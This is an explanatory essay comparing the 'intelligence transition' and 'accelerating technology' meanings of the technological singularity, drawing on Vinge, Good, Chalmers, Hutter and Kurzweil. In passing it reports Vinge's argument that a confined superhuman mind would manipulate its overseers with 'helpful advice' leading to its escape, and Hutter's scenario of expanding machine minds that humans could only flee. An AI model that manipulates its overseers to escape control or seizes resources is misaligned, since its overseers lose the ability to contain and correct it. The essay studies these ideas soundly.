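# The technological singularity: a new leading intelligence or a run of new technologies?

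## Origins and main meanings of the term

The technological singularity is a break in human history that some writers expect technology to cause. They disagree about what the break would be. On the intelligence-transition view, something smarter than present-day humans becomes the most capable intelligence on Earth, and this leads to new technologies. On the technology-series view, new technologies arrive faster and faster. Popular accounts reduce this second view to a list of new products.

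Both groups use the word "singularity", which comes from mathematics and physics. Some disputes about the idea stem from the word's meaning in those fields.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly, often because it has no finite value there. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. Physicists meet the same problem when they apply general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to the centre of a black hole, where the calculated density of matter and curvature of space-time are infinite. Stephen Hawking wrote that at such a point "our ability to predict the future would break down". The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes this line when it introduces the technological singularity.

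Growth over time can have a singularity too, though most growth does not. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation that separates the cases:

rate of growth of X = g × X^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge or technology, g is a constant, and φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more of it. If φ equals 1, X grows by the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth, and X remains finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, the percentage rises as X grows, and X becomes infinite on a definite date. The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year.

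| Year | Exponential growth (φ = 1) | Growth with a singularity (φ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 100 | 7.39 | the formula no longer applies |

The difference comes from the doubling times. The exponential quantity doubles about every 35 years indefinitely. The other quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, with each interval half the last. Those intervals add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 50. With a φ only slightly above 1, the quantity still becomes infinite, but later. At φ = 1.1, with the same start, this happens in year 500. For the first couple of decades, the two columns are close enough that noisy data would make it hard to tell which kind of growth was under way.

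An exponential curve does not lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense, though people often talk as if it did. The near-vertical stretch at the right-hand edge of an exponential chart depends on where the chart stops. Extending the chart by a few doublings and rescaling it moves the steep part to the new right-hand edge.

Some models do have φ above 1, such as one by the economist Michael Kremer that Sandberg describes. In this model, a larger population has more inventors, so technology improves faster. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. Population growth is therefore proportional to the square of the population, which is the φ = 2 case. World population stopped following this pattern in the 1970s.

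Some economists rule out such equations in advance because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty. A model can describe growth quite well for decades before the date at which its values become infinite, then stop applying because of something it left out, such as a shortage of resources. That date would then mark roughly when the old pattern of growth has to give way to another. Sandberg found that few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress, so the common objection that nothing in nature becomes infinite applies to almost nobody's view.

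### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of human history through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these made humanity appear to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

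That sentence is the only record, and because it is Ulam's paraphrase, it does not show which of the two men chose the word. Both would have known the mathematical term "essential singularity", a point near which a function comes as close as you like to practically any value rather than simply growing toward infinity. That meaning would suit a future that could go any way, but Ulam did not say whether he had it in mind. On the next page he described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique that extends a function beyond the region where it is known and fails at a singularity. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann had forecast the politics that led to the Second World War and its military events very well, but had been wrong about the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war.

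The remark names technology in general and changes in how people live as the cause, and does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann's own writing is just as broad. His 1950s essay *Can We Survive Technology?* argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached a limit in the first half of the twentieth century. The limit was on safety rather than on progress itself, because earlier growth had depended on having more geographical and political room to expand into.

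Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, attributed the singularity to a different cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then wrote about the idea in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists that piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the key passage, which opens with the prediction "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When that happens, Vinge wrote, history will reach the singularity. He thought the prospect was already affecting his fellow novelists. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead and keep the world intelligible needed a nuclear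 war in between.

Vinge, who popularized the term, later found Ulam's sentence and distinguished von Neumann's idea from his own. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, he judged that von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he granted that they both expected an unknowable situation, but for him the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". The term has therefore had both meanings from the start.

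Vinge's readers did not always distinguish his meaning from von Neumann's. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, a character explains the singularity with a garbled credit to Vinge, but in von Neumann's sense, as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The dictionary's definition now covers both meanings: the point at which innovation radically transforms society and, as a special case, the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence.

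### Attempts to separate the meanings

By 1998 the word "singularity" was common among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, and it had become hard to argue about. The economist Robin Hanson tried to make this easier by asking critics to address Vinge's version. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) reports that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on a mailing list. Two of the comments contain early attempts to sort the word's meanings.

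One sorting is Sandberg's, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on in his comment. Sandberg distinguished three versions:

- The Transcension: people become something more than human, by altering themselves or by moving their minds into computers.
- The Inflexion Point: technological progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment of fastest change, after which progress slows.
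- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon: a date after which present-day people can no longer predict or understand much of what goes on.

The Inflexion Point differs from Sandberg's other two versions because it defines the singularity as the moment when acceleration ends. On the standard S-curve, progress is fastest when half of everything achievable has been achieved. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three, because it is so overwhelming that people stop asking questions about it. In *The Singularity*, on his website's Transhuman Page, he admitted that the term had "no clear definition" and that its usual meaning conflated very fast change with humanity becoming posthuman.

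The other classification came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who split the idea into three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can foresee what happens after that. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling to avoid misunderstandings. He regretted that some writers had built unpredictability into the definition, because if nothing about the world after the singularity could be known, nobody would have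 a reason to work towards a good one.

Vinge's replies to the commentators are the best evidence of what he meant. He recognised the Wall, one of Sandberg's three versions, as part of his own. He had chosen the word "singularity" as a metaphor for "a place where a smooth simple model fails", and he conceded that its greatest weakness was probably the false suggestion that something becomes infinite. He put superintelligence at the centre of Bostrom's claims and called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of it. He still leaned towards unpredictability, though less firmly than before. He was ready to defend the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand.

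Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, produced the most influential classification of the term's meanings in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He described three schools of thought, each with a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely. |
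| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, until minds vastly beyond the human level exist. |

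According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another. If technology speeds up its own development, it will be able to improve on human intelligence sooner than people intuitively expect. The new minds will then develop more technology, and the world they make will be strange to people less intelligent than they are.

The strong claims contradict one another. His example extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099 to predict what computers will be like then. From 2007 that is 46 doublings, or an increase of about 70 trillion times. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before 2099, this forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because it predicts what minds greater than ours will build. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because the two-year doubling time comes from human engineers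 thinking at the speed of human brains, and there is no reason for it to stay at two years once minds that run at the speed of transistors do the engineering. The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also contradict each other, because if the future is "absolutely unpredictable", no one can confidently forecast that intelligence will shoot up until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky belonged to one of the schools he was describing, so his survey was not neutral. Only the boldest versions of the schools conflict. Someone could consistently believe in smooth curves until superhuman AI arrives and an explosion afterwards. The 2099 example rules out extending the smooth curve unchanged past that point. Yudkowsky also dismissed the Inflexion Point as a definition with no argument behind it, because little follows from the fact that change is fastest at some moment.

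Sandberg returned to the subject in a 2009 overview and counted nine meanings. The additions included a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity, and a "complexity disaster", in which society benefits from growing more interconnected but also becomes unstable, until a crisis changes the rules. He still found three main groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He added that authors often conflate things that would probably happen together but need not. They also differ on whether one small group would pull ahead or the whole economy would speed up, and on whether the change would take hours or generations.

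Amnon Eden instead looked for what the accounts share. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, concludes that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is faster and faster growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, whether it lasts hours or decades. Superintelligence, for Eden, means minds so far beyond the human range that IQ scores no longer apply. These minds might be machines, or they might be humans made smarter with machines or biology, which is called intelligence amplification. Eden regards these as two very different singularities, the first usually a threat and the second usually a hope, and blames much of the public confusion on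 mixing them up.

The formula helps to locate disagreements. For example, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity. But the formula does not capture what everyone means by the term. Eden treats von Neumann's remark as the model statement of discontinuity, yet it does not mention superintelligence. A definition that Eden and his colleagues had published three years earlier also left superintelligence out, and Eden explains in a footnote that they had taken it as implied. Someone who expects only an ever faster stream of inventions would not agree that it was.

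### Where the two conceptions fall

These classifications use different names and were made for different purposes, but they line up fairly well.

| Classification | Speed of technological change | Greater intelligence | Limit or break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 1998 | Inflexion Point | Transcension | Wall |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Accelerating Change | Intelligence Explosion | Event Horizon |
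| Eden, 2016 | Acceleration | Superintelligence | Discontinuity |

The technology-series view belongs in the column on speed. It may include artificial intelligence, but only as one more technology on the curve. The intelligence-transition view belongs in the column on greater intelligence, and its holders treat fast change and the limit of prediction as results of that greater intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the purest version of this view in *The Singularity*, where he equates a singularity with an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Both views share the last column, as von Neumann and Vinge both expected the future to become unpredictable, though for different reasons.

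Few writers use "singularity" to mean only the arrival of a superhuman intelligence or only the acceleration of technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, expects machines to surpass human intelligence as part of that change. The two views differ in which development a person would still call the singularity if only one occurred.

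Bostrom's 1998 comment describes a case that shows how the two meanings differ. He imagined a world without superintelligence but with mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost any object from individual molecules. Progress would be very fast by present standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because human designers would still need years to work out how to make most things that way. He thought there might still be a singularity with superintelligence and no nanotechnology. Vinge agreed about the nanotechnology-only world, and expected its progress to level off as the design problems became too complex. Someone who holds the technology-series view has no reason to agree with either of them, because on that view a singularity is happening if new inventions appear faster than people can absorb them, even if humans still design them.

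## The singularity as the arrival of a greater intelligence

People make technology by thinking, so their abilities limit what they can make and how soon. Most inventions leave that limit roughly where it was. This is why Bostrom and Vinge refused to count a world with mature nanotechnology but only human designers as a singularity. A mind better at design than any human would raise the limit, so later technologies would come sooner or take forms that people could not have designed.

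### Good's argument

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, predicted in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes this remark and traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 text by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. The version that people still quote came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes up a few sentences. With its unstated step written out, it runs as follows:

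1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Some of those machines will be better still at designing machines, and so on through later generations.
5. Conclusion: there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

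The argument depends most on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed everyone at law, chess and translation but could not design machines would be enormously useful, but human engineers would still have to design its successor at a human pace. If the machine could do the engineers' work, its own ability would help determine how good the next machine is. By contrast, a faster aircraft does not make anyone better at designing aircraft. Computers do help people design computers, but human ability sets the pace as long as people must do the hardest part of the work.

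Few would deny that design is intellectual work, but a critic can point out that producing each new machine also takes factories, materials and experiments, and that extra intelligence may speed these up much less than it speeds up design.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers explains why a machine that is better than people at designing machines should also be able to design one better than itself. It can design a machine better than any that humans can design, and that includes itself, because humans designed it. The same reasoning applies to its successor. The reasoning does not show how large each improvement will be, and Chalmers thinks much of the argument depends on this.

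Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people who quote him, including Chalmers, leave out this condition. Good expected new technologies to keep arriving, with ultraintelligent machines rather than people designing all later machines, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

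He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the rest of his argument is about what happens once such a machine exists, whenever that is.

### What Vinge counted as a greater intelligence

Good wrote only about machines. In his 1993 essay, Vinge credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway", but he allowed for four routes to superhuman intelligence:

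- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity.
- The links between computers and people become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the awake computer is clearly a separate machine mind. The network includes the people who use it, and the other two routes lead to altered humans. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification. He thought they would very likely be easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. His proposals included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and direct connections between nerves and electronics. He thought the internet might bring about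 the singularity before anything else on his list did.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would also be safer, but ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that a creature designed from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human, because humans have evolved to be competitive over millions of years.

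Including amplified humans makes the two conceptions harder to distinguish. Vinge wrote that every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. By that standard, a search engine or a phone is a small step towards the singularity. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Since he did not think the singularity had happened by 1993, his threshold must have been much higher, but he did not say how much amplification it would take. On the intelligence-transition view, a device's importance depends on how it changes its user's abilities, not on how new it is.

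Vinge also distinguished between faster minds and better ones when he argued that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He called this kind of mind, which is like a human's but faster, weakly superhuman.

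A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind than a human one. To show that speed cannot make up for missing abilities, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours, after which the dog would presumably still not understand arithmetic. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He did not claim to know what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech allows and to copy or merge parts of themselves.

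The dog example supports the claim that speed and quality differ, but it does not show that speed alone would achieve little. Unlike dogs, people write down what they learn and build on it. In a 2012 reply to commentaries on his paper, Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought the gap between this being and present-day people would be at least as wide as that between people and dogs. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, and he thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity. A weakly superhuman mind could still replace humans as the most capable intelligence on Earth.

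### New technology without a greater mind

"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this alternative from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end to progress.

Vinge's own version begins with the possibility that brains are much more powerful than most researchers thought. Some participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons do a great deal of computing. If they were right, the brain might have been ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. In that case, Vinge wrote, computers would improve until the early 2000s and then level off, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The machines would be very powerful, but none would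 wake up. People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress".

In this world people have the new technology but still have only their old minds to design more of it and use it. More products add to what people have to absorb, without making up for the shortage of designers who can cope with the complexity. A greater intelligence could do the design work and would understand the results. Vinge noted that Stent himself said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast. For Vinge, new technology alone is therefore not enough for a singularity, because a world could have an extraordinary amount of it and still be approaching a standstill.

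The contrast does not refute the technology-series view. Part of it is a choice about how to use the word "singularity", which Vinge acknowledged by writing "for me". The rest is a prediction that progress will level off if humans remain the designers, which someone who expects human invention to keep accelerating can reject. Some other writers also use "singularity" to mean something close to a glut of inventions that nobody can properly absorb. Vinge proposed levelling-off as a sign that the singularity was not coming. Computers kept improving well after the early 2000s, but that does not show that it is coming.

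*Singularity 101*, by Michael Anissimov and Roko Mijic, presented the intelligence-transition view to a general audience. It was the first of ten posts that the American magazine *GOOD* published between November 2009 and January 2010. Anissimov worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Mijic was a mathematics graduate who wrote about the future of humanity. In the second post, Mijic wrote that the singularity "isn't about shiny new gadgets" or people living as they do now in flashier surroundings. He thought that people overlook the importance of intelligence because everyone they know has it, whereas no chimpanzee has won a Nobel Prize in physics and no dog runs a large company.

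Even so, the series explains what is at stake mostly by listing technologies. The opening post begins with thousand-year lives, superhuman robots and virtual reality like that in the film *The Matrix*. Mijic's post ends by suggesting that a succession of self-improving intelligences could probably cure all human diseases, capture all the sun's energy and colonise the galaxy at close to the speed of light. The fifth post, *The Benefits of a Successful Singularity*, promises "a new world of abundance".

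Mijic's claim is consistent with his list, because the claim is about what the singularity is and the list is about what it could lead to. He would have no reason to call perfect virtual reality a singularity if human engineers built it without help from a greater mind. The arrival of a greater mind would be a singularity even if that mind never left the solar system. People often describe a cause by its effects when the cause is hard to picture, and nobody can easily picture a mind much better than a human one.

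The list is harder to reconcile with the opening post's claim that only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superintelligent machine would do. Mijic partly avoids the problem by writing about what the machines could do if someone set them to work on human problems. Whether they would depends on what they value. The fourth post, *Birthing Gods*, is therefore about whether people can make sure superintelligent machines are friendly.

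### The speed explosion

Good's argument depends on machines becoming better designers, but a related argument needs them only to become faster. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It starts from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years, and assumes that each doubling takes the designers two years of work. Once machines as intelligent as humans do that work, faster computers also make the designers faster.

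The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Thinking speed (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
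| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours short of 4 years | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 1,048,576 |

The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. If the total is T, the doublings after the first take T/2, because they repeat the whole series at half the length. So T = 2 + T/2, which gives T = 4. On paper, infinitely many doublings happen within four years. This growth has a true mathematical singularity, like the φ = 2 case in Sandberg's equation.

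The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Thinking is the only part of the work that takes time. Suppose that each doubling also requires six months to make the new chips, and that faster thought cannot shorten this. Ten doublings then take nine years and twenty take fourteen, and the speed is never infinite. The machines would still be thinking about a million times faster than people after fourteen years.
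- Every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one needed twice as much as the last, the added difficulty would cancel out the added speed. Every doubling would take two calendar years, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- Computers can keep getting faster without limit. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he thinks that the limits are probably far above the speed of human thought.
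- The two-year figure measures thought. Past doublings came from human engineers who also had factories, budgets and growing numbers of colleagues, and the argument treats the whole two years as thinking time.

Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. The example still shows that the exact four-year limit is much less robust than the broader conclusion that machines could come to think far faster than people.

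A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but Chalmers also considers them together. If each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step they rejected. He used three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

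1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers did not define the word to cover everything that might prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true.

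His main argument that AI will arrive relies on brain emulation, copying the brain's workings in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people will be able to emulate it, they will be able to create AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In his 2012 reply he gave this argument less weight, partly because intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if that took extraordinary luck.

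For the step to AI+, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving. Having children is a way to create human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. By contrast, researchers can improve a machine-learning program's learning method or train it for longer.

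The step to AI++ is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th passes 100 times the starting level. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Every machine in both series is more intelligent than its designer, but only the first series leads to an explosion.

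Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in results. He writes that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. A single example is weak support for a rule about machines more intelligent than any person. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking improvements reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each improvement, so the dispute is about whether machines can keep making improvements that large. He was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on this. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also treats growth from reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

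A parody of Good's argument shows why the proportionality thesis matters. Chalmers wrote it after a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley remarked that what applies to designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Suppose that a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. A superteacher could then train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that people may not know how to train the first superteacher, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit later gains. Good's argument has the same loop, so it needs something like the proportionality thesis, as well as the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, to establish an explosion.

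Another objection is that intelligence may not be a single, measurable thing. A critic on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009), who had heard Chalmers give an earlier version of the argument in a talk, complained that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper defines them, but the definitions still place minds on a scale of intelligence without stating how to measure it. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that same ability. It also requires other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to increase along with it. From this version he derives a list of what could go wrong.

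| Obstacle | How the explosion would fail | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on intelligence | Humans are already close to the maximum. | It would be surprising if evolution had stopped so near the top. |
| Failure of takeoff | Greater intelligence is possible, but people cannot create it. | People can probably emulate brains and then improve on them. |
| Diminishing returns | Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one. | This is perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. |
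| Lack of correlation | Machines become far better at programming but not at science or making peace. | Enough abilities will probably rise together to matter. |
| Situational defeaters | A disaster or a shortage of resources halts the process. | Nobody can rule out disasters. Energy will probably last for many generations of AI+. |
| Motivational defeaters | People or machines choose not to build successors, or prevent others from doing so. | These are the most likely defeaters. |

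The motivational defeaters include choices by the machines themselves. An AI+ might decide that a more intelligent successor would not serve its interests, or its designers might have made it unwilling to build one. When Chalmers discussed these issues with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they considered whether the US government might try to prevent AI+. Their consensus was that it would not, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power would develop AI+ first.

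If intelligence has an upper limit, whether its growth looks like an "explosion" depends on the scale used to measure it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and uses a measure that runs from 0 to 1. A perfect agent would have the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Real systems could approach that score in ever smaller steps, which does not sound like an explosion. But if the score I is converted to 1/(1 − I), then 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the same progress appears to explode. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for a game like chess, where perfect play exists in theory. He does not know whether the real world has a similar limit, though he doubts that humans are near it.

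### Whether anyone would notice

Hutter also asks who would experience an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, with ordinary humans watching from outside. If more computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change within their world, because their thoughts and clocks run faster together. The outside world, however, seems to them to slow down.

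The humans outside would notice at first. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they might not recognise what they saw as intelligence, because an efficient society would have reason to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither the insiders nor the outsiders experience one.

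Chalmers thinks that both groups would be more likely to notice. The insiders could probably compare themselves with some processes that had not sped up. They could also recognise better methods of thinking, even if they could not recognise greater speed. His answer fits Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity, because a mind that had only become faster might feel no change, while one that had become better could solve problems it could not solve before.

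The effect on the humans outside depends largely on where the extra computing power comes from. If the programs only make better use of the matter they already have, Hutter expects the explosion to look from outside like an interesting physical process, similar to a black hole seen from a safe distance. If they keep turning more matter into computers, the outsiders will have to compete with them for resources. Hutter thinks the outsiders could probably only flee, and that the programs would soon be expanding too fast to outrun.

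## The singularity as accelerating technology

Ray Kurzweil also expects machines to become more intelligent than people, but he treats this as one stage in an acceleration that began billions of years ago. Kurzweil is an American inventor who developed early speech recognition software and has published forecasts since the 1980s. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, says in The Technium that Kurzweil "seized on" Vinge's singularity metaphor. Vinge had used it for the arrival of smarter minds, but Kurzweil applied it to a whole period of extremely fast change.

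Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined the singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound" that it breaks the continuity of human history. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, similarly defined it as a future period when change is fast and deep enough to transform human life irreversibly. Neither definition mentions intelligence. By these definitions alone, Kurzweil sees the singularity as a run of new technologies, but his explanation of how change could become so fast makes his position more mixed.

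### How the law works

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He counts technology as an evolutionary process that continues the biological one. The law combines three mechanisms:

1. People use tools to build better tools. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so the next generation arrives sooner.
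2. Success attracts resources. As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it and spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. New methods replace exhausted ones. Kurzweil calls a basic technical approach, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, a paradigm. Each paradigm improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Engineers then move to another, and overall growth continues.

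Kurzweil expresses the first two mechanisms as equations. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the stock of knowledge about building computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁ × W

rate of growth of W = c₂ × V

Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. W therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially:

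rate of growth of W = c₂ × N × V

Now the percentage by which W grows each year is proportional to spending, N. If spending doubles every ten years, so does the percentage growth rate. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The solution he prints contains a minor error, because it simplifies to a curve whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially. His assumptions do produce a double exponential when solved correctly, and the formula he fits to historical data is also a double exponential.

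The equations assume that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder to make, growth is slower. Even if they don't, neither version of the model reaches infinity at any date. Kurzweil agrees that growth will remain finite, but writes that it will look like a rupture to people whose minds have not improved.

### The chart of 49 machines

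Kurzweil's main evidence comes from 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. For each, he worked out how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that they curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001, it was doubling about every year.

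The chart covers five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He saw the four earlier changes of method as evidence that the growth did not depend on any one method.

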